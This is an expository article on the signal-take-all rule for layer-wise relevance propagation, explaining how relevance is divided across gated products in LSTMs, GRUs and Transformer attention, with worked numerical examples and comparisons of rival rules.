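# The signal-take-all rule for explaining products in recurrent networks and Transformer attention

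## How do explanation methods share out a prediction, and why do products cause trouble?

The signal-take-all rule is a convention in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for explaining neural networks' predictions. LRP works backward from a network's output, layer by layer, to give each input a score for its contribution. When a network multiplies a value that carries information (the signal) by a value that scales it (the gate), the rule assigns all the credit to the signal. Leila Arras and co-workers introduced the rule in 2017 for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. Transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, contain similar products, and some explanation methods for Transformers apply the same rule by treating one factor as a constant.

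LRP is a feature attribution method, which means it gives each feature of the input, such as a word in a review or a pixel in a photograph, a number for its part in one particular prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method makes assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The rule for products is one of these assumptions, and changing it changes the explanation even though the network stays the same.

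### Relevance in a weighted sum

A weighted sum is the easiest model to explain. Suppose a program scores film reviews by adding 2 for every "good" and subtracting 3 for every "dull". A review with three "good"s and one "dull" scores 6 − 3 = 3. "Good" contributed 6 and "dull" contributed −3, and there is no obvious reason to divide the score differently.

The linear model computes $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, where the $x_i$ are the inputs, the $w_i$ are weights fixed during training, and $b$ is a constant called the bias. The contribution of input $i$, called its relevance, is $R_i = w_i x_i$. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues use the linear case to set out what an explanation should look like. The relevances add up to the output, apart from the bias. They depend on the input as well as the model, so a word that does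 not occur in a review has zero relevance even if its weight is large. Their sign is also meaningful. In a classifier for urban scenes, buildings and cars would have positive relevance, while trees and wild animals would have negative relevance. A plain derivative does not meet this standard even for a linear model, because the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ whatever the input.

### The backward pass

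A deep network stacks many weighted sums in layers and applies a simple nonlinear function after each of them, so the contributions of the original inputs are no longer visible at the output. LRP, which Sebastian Bach and co-workers published in 2015, breaks the problem into small steps. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the prediction score, usually the raw class score before the network converts it to a probability. Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it. If $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the amount that neuron $k$ passes to neuron $j$ in the layer below, then

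$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

The left-hand equation expresses conservation, which means that a neuron passes down exactly as much relevance as it received. Because this holds at every neuron, it also holds between layers and across the whole network, so the relevances of the inputs sum to the prediction. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare conservation to Kirchhoff's law for electric charge. *HiLRP* (2026), a study of attribution for image Transformers, treats it as the feature that sets LRP apart from methods that rank pixels by an unconstrained score. But conservation fixes only the total. A rule that gave every neuron below an equal share would satisfy it and explain very little, so each type of layer needs its own rule for dividing relevance.

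For a weighted sum the usual choice is the epsilon rule, which divides relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed. Write $a_j$ for the values in the lower layer and $a_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$ for the sum above them. Then

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(a_k)}\, R_k,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, the stabilizer, which keeps the denominator away from zero.

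Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −2, and a bias of 1. The contributions are 6, −2 and 1, which sum to 5. If the neuron holds relevance 30 and $\varepsilon$ is zero, the inputs receive 36 and −12. The bias receives the remaining 6, which never reaches the input layer because a bias has no inputs of its own. If $\varepsilon$ is instead 1, far larger than the 0.001 that Arras and colleagues used in their sentiment experiment, the denominator becomes 6. The inputs then receive 30 and −10 and the bias receives 5, for a total of 25, while the stabilizer absorbs the other 5.

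The stabilizer causes this loss, but it also shrinks the shares, which become very large when large contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 10 and −9.9 sum to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99. A stabilizer of 0.1 halves both shares, and so also halves their total. In practice, conservation is therefore exact only up to biases and stabilizers. These deviations are small and understood, and they differ from the trouble that products cause.

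### The link to gradients

Gradient×Input is an older and simpler explanation. It multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. On a linear layer it coincides with the epsilon rule at $\varepsilon = 0$, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove in a few lines. Suppose the relevance above is already $R_k = a_k \cdot \partial f/\partial a_k$. By the chain rule, the derivative at the lower neuron is $\sum_k w_{jk}\, \partial f / \partial a_k$. Multiply by $a_j$, replace $\partial f/\partial a_k$ with $R_k / a_k$, and the result is

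$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\, R_k,$$

the epsilon rule without its stabilizer.

The agreement extends to networks that use the rectifier (ReLU) as their nonlinear function, which replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive values unchanged. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) argues that relevance passes through an active rectifier intact because its slope is 1, and that an inactive rectifier has no relevance to pass because it outputs zero.

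LRP and Gradient×Input give different results for curved functions such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). LRP normally passes relevance through the function unchanged. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this as a modified gradient, in which the ratio of the function's output to its input replaces its slope. At an input of 2, where tanh is nearly flat, Gradient×Input passes only about 15% of the relevance, while LRP passes all of it.

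### Where recurrent networks and attention multiply

The products $a_j w_{jk}$ in a weighted sum cause no difficulty, because the weight is part of the model and is the same for every input, so all the credit goes to the value $a_j$. Products become difficult to explain when the network computes both factors from the input.

Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks do this throughout. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory, the cell state $c_t$, which it updates at each time step $t$. With $x_t$ as the current input and $y_{t-1}$ as the previous output, the equations in their common form are

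$$z_t = \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z) \quad \text{(cell input)}$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t-1} + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$

$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \quad \text{(cell state)}$$

$$y_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \quad \text{(cell output)}$$

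Here $W$, $U$ and $b$ are trained weights and biases, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate controls how much of the value it multiplies gets through, from almost none when the gate is near 0 to almost all when it is near 1.

A Transformer has no such memory. Its attention heads mix information between positions in the text instead. Each position $i$ supplies a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, each position $j$ that gathers information supplies a query vector $q_j$, and the head computes

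$$y_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{ji} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the match scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. These weights scale the value vectors much as LSTM gates scale their signals.

| Product | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to LSTM memory | input gate $i_t$ | cell input $z_t$ |
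| Keeping old LSTM memory | forget gate $f_t$ | previous cell state $c_{t-1}$ |
| Producing LSTM output | output gate $o_t$ | squashed cell state $\tanh(c_t)$ |
| Mixing in an attention head | attention weight $\alpha_{ji}$ | value vector $v_i$ |

Attention contains one more product, between queries and keys inside the softmax. An explanation method has to handle this product only if it sends relevance into the attention weights.

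### Why a product has no natural division

For a sum, there is a simple way to check who contributed what: take one input away and see what changes. The leave-one-out score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with feature $i$ removed. Delete "dull" from the film review above and the score rises from 3 to 6, so the leave-one-out score of "dull" is −3, exactly its relevance. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, note that this agreement holds for purely linear networks in general.

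The product $p = g \cdot s$ with gate $g = 0.5$ and signal $s = 4$ equals 2. Setting either factor to zero lowers the product by the full 2, so the two leave-one-out scores add up to 4, although there is only 2 to share. The excess grows with more factors. You and colleagues point out that for 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, setting any one factor to zero removes all 24, so the scores add up to 72.

Building the product up from zero does not settle how to divide it between the factors either. If both factors start at zero and we switch on the gate first, the product stays at 0 and the whole gain comes when we add the signal. If we reverse the order, the whole gain comes with the gate. Both first derivatives of $g \cdot s$ are also zero at that starting point, so the entire product is a second-order term that belongs to the two factors jointly. Samek and colleagues write that the two inputs of the function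 $x \cdot y$ "only matter jointly".

A rule that conserves relevance therefore needs something besides the arithmetic to decide how to divide relevance between the two factors. The split can be based on the different roles of gate and signal, as in the signal-take-all rule, or the rule can give each factor half.

Gradient×Input makes no such choice, and its total comes out wrong. Let the product hold relevance $R = p \cdot \partial f/\partial p$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $g$ is $s$, and with respect to $s$ it is $g$. The chain rule then gives

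$$R_g = g \cdot s \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial p} = R, \qquad R_s = s \cdot g \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial p} = R.$$

Each factor receives the full $R$, so the total is $2R$. If the network's output is $3p$ in the example above, $R$ is 6, and Gradient×Input credits 6 each to the gate and the signal. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) prove that gradient-style propagation also doubles relevance when it passes through a product of two matrices, the form that attention takes, but conserves it through an addition.

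For a single product, Gradient×Input gives the same numbers as leave-one-out. These numbers are a sensible measure of what would be lost without each factor, but they cannot serve as shares of one total.

Halving all the relevances at the end also wouldn't repair the explanation, because the surplus changes as it travels further down. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid of some weighted sum $u$, so $g = \sigma(u)$. The slope of the sigmoid is $g(1-g)$, and the gate's relevance $R$ becomes $u(1-g)R$ one step lower. For $u = 2$, a mostly open gate, that is about $0.24R$. For $u = -2$, a mostly closed gate, it is about $-1.76R$, which is larger in magnitude than the signal's $R$ and so flips the sign of the total. The error therefore depends on the state of each gate for each input. Arras and colleagues called an earlier comparison of LSTM explanations by Ancona and co-workers inconclusive about LRP because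 it had used ordinary gradients to send relevance through products.

### Testing an explanation

The true relevances inside a trained network are unknown, so researchers mostly test explanations indirectly. A perturbation test removes or adds inputs in order of relevance and measures how the prediction changes. In their sentiment experiment, Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 test sentences that were at least ten words long. If the LSTM had classified a sentence correctly, they deleted the most relevant words first, which should make accuracy fall fast if the explanation is good. If the LSTM had been wrong, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the true class, which should make accuracy rise.

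Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, also ran the procedure in reverse. They started with a sentence of only "unknown word" placeholders, restored the real words from most to least relevant, and recorded how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. In a separate pruning test, they first replaced the words with the smallest absolute relevance, which should barely change the output.

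Such tests have known weaknesses. Deleting words can make a sentence ungrammatical, and that alone may cause some of the change in the output. The choice of measure also matters. *HiLRP* compared 14 attribution methods on 10 image architectures and found that one measure, Faithfulness Correlation, was indistinguishable from noise in every case where it was defined. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) ranked explanation methods with a perturbation test and used the same test to select LRP's rules for each architecture. LRP ranked first in every case, but selecting its rules this way gave it an advantage.

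Another way to test an explanation is to compare each input's relevance with its leave-one-out score, the change in the prediction when that input is removed. You et al. use these scores as a reference because they depend only on the function the network computes, not on how the code arranges the arithmetic. However, they take much more computation. A 500-word review needs 500 extra runs of the network, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. Leave-one-out scores also miss redundancy. If two words carry the same evidence, removing either one alone may change almost nothing, so both score near zero. A perturbation test deletes words cumulatively and can detect the effect of removing both, so the two kinds of test may rank explanation methods differently.

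## What does the signal-take-all rule do inside an LSTM?

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended LRP to LSTMs and to gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler kind of recurrent network. They treated such a network as a mixture of two operations. Weighted sums follow the epsilon rule, as they do elsewhere. The other operation is a product $z_j = z_g \cdot z_s$, in which a "gate" neuron scales a "source" neuron. If the product holds relevance $R_j$, the rule is

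$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j.$$

The source neuron receives all of the relevance $R_j$ and passes it back to the inputs that determined the neuron's value. The gate receives none, so neither does the weighted sum that set it. The rationale for the rule was that a gate only regulates information and carries none itself. The rule involves no division, so it needs no stabilizer and conserves relevance exactly.

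Two years later, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared four rules for products. They named this rule LRP-all, for "signal-take-all", and renamed the source neuron the signal neuron.

### Telling the gate from the signal

Multiplication is symmetric, so the product alone doesn't determine which factor is the gate. Arras and her co-workers identify the gate by the function that computed each factor. The gate comes out of a sigmoid, and the other factor is the signal. This distinguishes the gate from the signal in all three products of a standard LSTM. Two of the signals, the cell input and the squashed cell state, come out of a tanh and lie between −1 and 1. The third, the previous cell state, is a running total that can grow well beyond 1.

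A GRU has no separate cell state and keeps everything in a single vector $h_t$. Its reset gate $r_t$ and update gate $u_t$ are both sigmoids, and it computes

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b\big), \qquad h_t = (1 - u_t) \odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

One of the three products has the factor $1 - u_t$ where an LSTM would have a forget gate. The 2017 paper also counts one minus a sigmoid as a gate, which makes sense because $1 - \sigma(a) = \sigma(-a)$. The signals are then the old state $h_{t-1}$, which appears in two of the products, and the candidate state $\tilde h_t$.

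The activation function can't be used to tell the gate from the signal if both factors come out of a sigmoid. Some LSTMs are designed this way because it keeps the memory from shrinking, which makes them easier to explain. One can still identify the gate by its position in the cell, but in their chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues suggest a different rule for such products.

### Three rival rules

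The proportional rule appeared within weeks of the signal-take-all rule. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, applied LRP to a Chinese-to-English translation model built from GRUs. They wanted to know how much each word had contributed to the model's internal states. For a weighted sum they divided relevance in proportion to the terms, and for a product they kept this formula but dropped the weights. With gate $g$, signal $s$ and relevance $R$, it reads

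$$R_g = \frac{g}{g+s}\,R, \qquad R_s = \frac{s}{g+s}\,R.$$

This divides the product $g \cdot s$ as though it were the sum $g + s$, a quantity that the network never computes.

In *RUDDER*, a paper on reinforcement learning, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) derived a similar formula differently. They assumed that both factors are positive and approximated the product near a point $(a, a)$ by its linear terms, $a(g-a)$ for one factor and $a(s-a)$ for the other. As $a$ shrinks to zero, the ratio of these terms approaches $g : s$.

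However, the terms also shrink to zero. With factors of 0.8 and 0.5 and $a = 0.01$, they add up to about 0.013, while the product is 0.4. The ratio therefore comes from an approximation that leaves out nearly all of the product. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also rescaled each factor to between 0 and 1 before taking the ratio. The LRP-prop formula tested in the 2019 papers omits this step.

The equal-split rule, which gives each factor $R/2$, comes from the same appendix of *RUDDER*, where it is an alternative to the preferred proportional rule. A second alternative uses logarithms and favors whichever factor is closer to its maximum. *MambaLRP* (2024), a method for explaining a newer family of sequence models, uses the equal split at those models' multiplicative gates.

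Arras, Osman and colleagues added the absolute-value rule to their comparison as a variant of their own. It is the proportional rule with the minus signs removed:

$$R_g = \frac{|g|}{|g|+|s|}\,R, \qquad R_s = \frac{|s|}{|g|+|s|}\,R.$$

Accounts of this rule differ on which values it compares. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) describes it as comparing the values before the activation functions. Because those values have no upper limit, the study used the values after the activation functions instead. It rejected signal-take-all because the signal branch and the gate branch of its network both contribute to the attention weight. The formulas of Arras, Osman and colleagues apply to the two factors being multiplied, as do the examples below.

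Suppose a gate of 0.8 multiplies a signal of −0.5, giving −0.4. Suppose also that the product's relevance is −0.4, meaning that it counts against the class in question.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate in the example | Signal in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all (LRP-all) | $0$ | $R$ | 0 | −0.40 |
| Equal-split (LRP-half) | $R/2$ | $R/2$ | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Absolute-value (LRP-abs) | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | −0.25 | −0.15 |
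| Proportional (LRP-prop) | $\frac{g}{g+s}R$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R$ | −1.07 | +0.67 |

Every row adds up to −0.4, so we can't use conservation to choose between the rules. But the product is negative only because the signal is negative, yet the proportional rule gives the signal positive relevance, as if it had supported the class.

The same problem arises whenever the signal is negative. A sigmoid gate is always positive, so the two fractions then have opposite signs, and one factor receives relevance of the wrong sign. The amounts can also become very large. If the signal is −0.79 instead of −0.5, the product is −0.632 and the denominator is only 0.01, so the gate receives about −50.6 and the signal about +49.9.

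A stabilizer limits the damage but absorbs some of the relevance. In their sentiment experiment, Arras and colleagues had to raise it to 0.2 to make the proportional rule numerically stable, compared with 0.001 for the other rules. In the example from the table, a stabilizer of 0.2 changes the shares to −0.64 and +0.40. The signal still has the wrong sign, and 40% of the relevance is lost.

The rescaling in *RUDDER* would avoid the sign problem. On the tanh range from −1 to 1, a signal of −0.5 lies a quarter of the way up, so it becomes 0.25. The gate stays at 0.8, so its share is about −0.30 and the signal's is about −0.10.

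Both the proportional and the absolute-value rule compare the size of the gate with the size of the signal, and it is hard to see what that comparison means. If the gate becomes 0.5 and the signal −0.8, the product is still −0.4, but the absolute-value rule now gives −0.15 to the gate and −0.25 to the signal, the reverse of before. The proportional rule gives +0.67 to the gate and −1.07 to the signal. The signal-take-all and equal-split rules give the same shares as before.

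### The backward pass through the cell

In the sentiment model of the 2017 paper, each class score is a weighted sum of the entries of the LSTM's final output vector $y_T$. The explanation starts from the score of one class, which the epsilon rule divides among those entries. The relevance then goes back through the cell, one time step at a time.

1. At the output gate, $y_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ is a product. The gate $o_t$ receives 0 and $\tanh(c_t)$ receives all of $R_{y_t}$. LRP passes relevance through the tanh unchanged, so the full amount arrives at the memory cell $c_t$.

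2. The memory cell also fed the next time step, so it collects relevance from there as well:
$$R_{c_t} = R_{y_t} + R_{c_t \leftarrow c_{t+1}}.$$
At the last time step the second term is zero.

3. The memory is a sum of what the cell kept and what it added, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$. The epsilon rule divides $R_{c_t}$ between these two terms in proportion to their values.

4. Each term is itself a product. The forget gate $f_t$ receives 0 and the previous memory $c_{t-1}$ takes the share of the first term. The input gate $i_t$ also receives 0, and the cell input $z_t$ takes the share of the second. Without the stabilizer, the result for each entry is
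$$R_{c_{t-1} \leftarrow c_t} = \frac{f_t\, c_{t-1}}{c_t}\,R_{c_t}, \qquad R_{z_t} = \frac{i_t\, z_t}{c_t}\,R_{c_t}.$$

5. The cell input is the tanh of a weighted sum, $W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z$. Its relevance passes through the tanh, and the epsilon rule divides it among the entries of the current word vector $x_t$, the entries of the previous output $y_{t-1}$, and the bias.

6. The relevance of $y_{t-1}$, also called the previous hidden state, enters time step $t-1$ at its output gate, and the procedure repeats.

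When the pass reaches the first word, each entry of each word vector has a relevance value, and a word's relevance is the sum of the values in its vector. The sentiment model has a second LSTM that reads the sentence from right to left and contributes to the same class scores. Relevance flows back through it in the same way.

*LRP for LSTM*, the reference implementation of the 2017 paper, has only one propagation function, which handles weighted sums, and applies it to $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ and $i_t \odot z_t$ as if each product were a single value. It has an array for the relevance of the cell input but none for the three gates. An optional setting spreads the relevance of biases and stabilizers over the inputs so users can check whether the total relevance matches the class score. The code's comments recommend leaving this setting off for actual explanations.

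An LSTM computes four weighted sums from $x_t$ and $y_{t-1}$, one for the cell input and one for each of the three gates. Under the signal-take-all rule, the backward pass uses only the cell input's weights, $W_z$ and $U_z$. Each sum has the same number of weights, so three quarters of the cell's weights never carry relevance. Under the other rules, the gates also pass their shares of relevance back to the same words through their own weights.

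### Two time steps with numbers

Consider an LSTM with a single memory cell that starts at zero and reads two words. At the first word the input gate is 0.9 and the cell input is 0.5, so the memory becomes 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. At the second word the forget gate is 0.8, the input gate is 0.5 and the cell input is −0.2. The memory is then

$$c_2 = 0.8 \cdot 0.45 + 0.5 \cdot (-0.2) = 0.36 - 0.10 = 0.26.$$

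Suppose the final memory has a relevance of 0.26, equal to its value. The epsilon rule assigns 0.36 to the old memory's term and −0.10 to the new one. The forget gate receives nothing, so all 0.36 goes to $c_1$. The input gates also receive nothing, and the memory was empty before the first word, so the full 0.36 goes from $c_1$ to the first cell input, $z_1$, and the −0.10 goes to the second, $z_2$. In this explanation, the first word raised the memory by 0.36 and the second lowered it by 0.10.

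Although the gates receive zero relevance, their values affect the relevance of the signals. The relevance of $z_1$, for example, is 0.8 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.36. If the forget gate were 0.2 instead of 0.8, that relevance would fall to 0.09 and the final memory would be −0.01. If the second input gate were 0.9, $z_2$ would receive −0.18, and if that gate were closed, $z_2$ would receive nothing. Halving the output gate halves the LSTM's output, the relevance that enters the memory, and every relevance further down.

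Samek and colleagues therefore compare a gate to a connection weight, which also receives no relevance, though a gate, unlike a weight, changes with the input. In this example, if the second word lowered the forget gate from 0.8 to 0.2, the first word receives less relevance, but the second word receives none for causing the change.

In a full LSTM, part of the −0.10 at $z_2$ travels further back through the previous hidden state. Suppose that the weighted sum behind $z_2$ consists of −0.3 from the second word and +0.1 from the previous output $y_1$, with no bias. It equals −0.2, and since tanh is nearly a straight line there, $z_2$ is about −0.2 as well. The epsilon rule then gives

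$$R_{x_2} = \frac{-0.3}{-0.2} \cdot (-0.10) = -0.15, \qquad R_{y_1} = \frac{0.1}{-0.2} \cdot (-0.10) = +0.05.$$

The +0.05 passes through the first output gate and is added to the 0.36 in $c_1$, and the sum ends at $z_1$. The first word now has 0.41 and the second −0.15, which still add up to 0.26. The first word gains because its output counteracted the negative second input.

The rival rules give very different results for the same two steps. In the comparison below, each rule starts from 0.26 in the final memory, and the relevance assigned to $z_2$ stays there.

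| Rule | First cell input $z_1$ | Second cell input $z_2$ | Forget and input gates together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0.36 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Equal-split | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Absolute-value | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.24 |
| Proportional | 0.05 | +0.07 | 0.15 |

Under the equal-split and absolute-value rules, most of the relevance goes to the gates. It would eventually reach the words, but in amounts that depend on the gates' weights. The proportional rule gives the second cell input more positive relevance than the first, even though the second lowered the memory and the first raised it.

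### Why relevance fades for distant steps

The relevance of $z_1$ contained the factor 0.8 because its contribution passed through one forget gate. Over a longer sequence these factors multiply, as Arras and colleagues show for a simplified LSTM in which the cell input depends only on the current word and not on the previous output. This simplification removes the indirect path through $y_1$ in the example. The derivation also leaves out the stabilizer and assumes that the network makes its prediction after the last step, $T$.

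Write the relevance of the final memory as $R_{c_T} = \kappa\, c_T$, where $\kappa$ is just the ratio of the two. One step back, the rule gives

$$R_{c_{T-1}} = \frac{f_T\, c_{T-1}}{c_T} \cdot \kappa\, c_T = f_T\, c_{T-1}\, \kappa.$$

The final memory $c_T$ has cancelled, and the result has the same form as before with an extra factor $f_T$. Another step back adds the factor $f_{T-1}$, and so on. At step $t$ the cell input takes the fraction $i_t z_t / c_t$ of the memory's relevance, so

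$$R_{z_t} = \kappa \cdot i_t z_t \cdot \prod_{\tau = t+1}^{T} f_\tau.$$

The ratio $\kappa$ is the same for every time step. The middle part, $i_t z_t$, is what the step wrote into memory, and the relevance has the same sign as $i_t z_t$ if $\kappa$ is positive. The product of forget gates is the fraction of that contribution that remains at the end.

This product shrinks exponentially with distance unless the forget gates stay at 1. With every forget gate at 0.9, a contribution from 20 steps before the end keeps about 12% of its size. At 0.5, about a thousandth remains after 10 steps, while at 0.99, about 37% remains after 100. A single forget gate near zero removes nearly everything written before it.

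In the simplified cell this fading is accurate, because the network's own memory fades in the same way. Unrolling the equation for the memory gives

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} i_t z_t \prod_{\tau=t+1}^{T} f_\tau,$$

and each relevance is $\kappa$ times the matching term. A standard LSTM has other routes, since an early word can affect later cell inputs through the hidden state. Some relevance returns along those routes, and the product of forget gates no longer describes the whole result.

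The equal-split rule adds a second kind of fading, unrelated to what the network forgets. It gives half of the remaining relevance to each forget gate and then half of what is left to the input gate, so the formula for $R_{z_t}$ gains a factor of $(1/2)^{T-t+1}$. Even if all the forget gates are fully open, a cell input ten steps before the end receives 1/2048 of what the signal-take-all rule would give it.

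Fixing the forget gates at 1 removes the fading. Arjona-Medina and colleagues did this in an LSTM that they designed for LRP, with cell inputs that are always positive. Each cell input then receives relevance in proportion to its contribution $i_t z_t$. A cell input that supplied a tenth of the final memory receives a tenth of the memory's relevance, however long ago the network read the word. To derive this, they treated the input gate "like a weight" for the cell input, which is in effect the signal-take-all rule, although they preferred a proportional split for products in general. They also warned that a network may use its gates even though the gates receive no relevance, which could lead to inconsistencies.

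## Why should the gate receive nothing?

In their chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues give two arguments for the signal-take-all rule. The first is that the LSTM's designers introduced gates only to control the flow of information. The second is a mathematical derivation, which is more precise but needs several assumptions.

### Control and information

Gates affect the prediction, but the relevance $R$ of the product already includes their effect, as in the two-step example. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* gives this as the intuition behind the rule.

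This is correct, but the signal's effect is also already in $R$, because halving the signal halves $g \cdot s$ just as halving the gate does. The same reasoning would therefore support giving everything to the gate. Choosing the signal over the gate depends on the premise that the signal carries information and the gate only regulates it.

That premise describes what gates are designed to do, which is to reweight the signal. Samek and colleagues call this the gates' "expected role". But training adjusts a gate's weights only to improve predictions, and doesn't restrict the gate to that role.

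### Deep Taylor decomposition

The mathematical argument uses deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, developed because researchers had chosen LRP's rules mostly by trial and intuition. It starts from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value and slopes there. The reference is a root point $\tilde x$, where the function is zero. Then

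$$f(x) = \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde x} (x_i - \tilde x_i) + \varepsilon.$$

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one input. The remainder $\varepsilon$ contains the second-order and higher terms. The method omits these because most involve several inputs at once and are hard to divide among those inputs. It therefore conserves relevance only if the omitted terms sum to zero.

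The only free choice is the root point. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a function that detects buildings in photographs. A good root is the input photograph with the building blurred, because the two images then differ only in the building. Montavon and colleagues therefore look for a root close to the actual input, such as the nearest one.

Finding such a point for a whole deep network is slow and sometimes impossible. Deep Taylor decomposition instead works on one neuron at a time. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the values in the layer below, finds a root of that small function, and repeats the step for lower layers.

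The choice of root determines the rule. For example, a neuron that computes $3x_1 + x_2$ has the value 5 when its inputs are 1 and 2. If its relevance is also 5, expanding at the nearest root, (−0.5, 1.5), gives the inputs relevances of 3 · 1.5 = 4.5 and 1 · 0.5 = 0.5. But if the inputs come from rectifiers, they can't be negative. Montavon and colleagues require an admissible root, meaning one that the layer below could produce, and the only one here is (0, 0). The relevances are then 3 and 2, the same as under the epsilon rule without its stabilizer.

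A neuron's true relevance is too complicated to expand because it depends on everything above the neuron in the network. The method therefore also replaces it with a simpler relevance model, the neuron's value multiplied by a constant $c$. Samek and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the factor multiplying the neuron's value depends on the lower layer only through nested sums, where each value has little influence.

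### The derivation for a gated product

Arras and colleagues apply this method to a sigmoid gate and a tanh signal. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the weighted sums that enter the two functions, so that $g = \sigma(z_g)$ and $s = \tanh(z_s)$. The relevance model is

$$\hat R(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g) \cdot \tanh(z_s) \cdot c,$$

with $c$ set so that the model matches the product's actual relevance at the observed point.

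The model is zero only where one of its factors is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, while tanh is zero at $z_s = 0$. Every root therefore has $\tilde z_s = 0$, and the root nearest to the observed point is $(z_g, 0)$, which leaves the gate as it was. The first-order terms are

$$R_g = \sigma'(\tilde z_g) \cdot \tanh(\tilde z_s) \cdot c \cdot (z_g - \tilde z_g),$$

$$R_s = \sigma(\tilde z_g) \cdot \tanh'(\tilde z_s) \cdot c \cdot (z_s - \tilde z_s).$$

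The gate's term is zero because $\tanh(0) = 0$, and also because the difference $z_g - \tilde z_g$ is zero at the nearest root. Tanh has slope 1 at zero, so the signal's term is $g \cdot c \cdot z_s$.

The product holds relevance $g \cdot c \cdot \tanh(z_s)$, which the linear term only approximates. For $z_s = 0.2$, the linear term is only about 1% too large. For $z_s = 2$, it has a factor of 2 where the model has 0.96, so the signal would receive more than twice the available relevance. The signal-take-all rule uses the factor of 0.96 instead. It follows the expansion in giving the gate nothing, but sets the signal's share by conservation.

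Samek and colleagues point out that the error at this root depends only on the signal. If $z_s$ is small enough that tanh is nearly linear, the error is negligible no matter how open the gate is.

The mismatch disappears when the signal passes through no curved function. If $s = z_s$, the relevance model along the line from the root to the observed point is $g \cdot c \cdot z_s$, which is linear in $z_s$, so the linear term is exact. The linear term is also exact for a rectifier when $z_s$ is positive, because the rectifier is linear there. When $z_s$ is negative, the product is zero and there is no relevance to assign.

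In a standard LSTM, the expansion is exact for the forget gate because it multiplies the previous cell state without a tanh in between. The output gate multiplies $\tanh(c_t)$, so the mismatch can be large. At a cell state of 3, the linear term is about three times the relevance to be assigned.

### Can the gate and the signal vary separately?

The expansion treats $z_g$ and $z_s$ as independent variables. In an LSTM, both are weighted sums of the same word vector and the same previous output, so an input change that removes the signal will usually alter the gate too.

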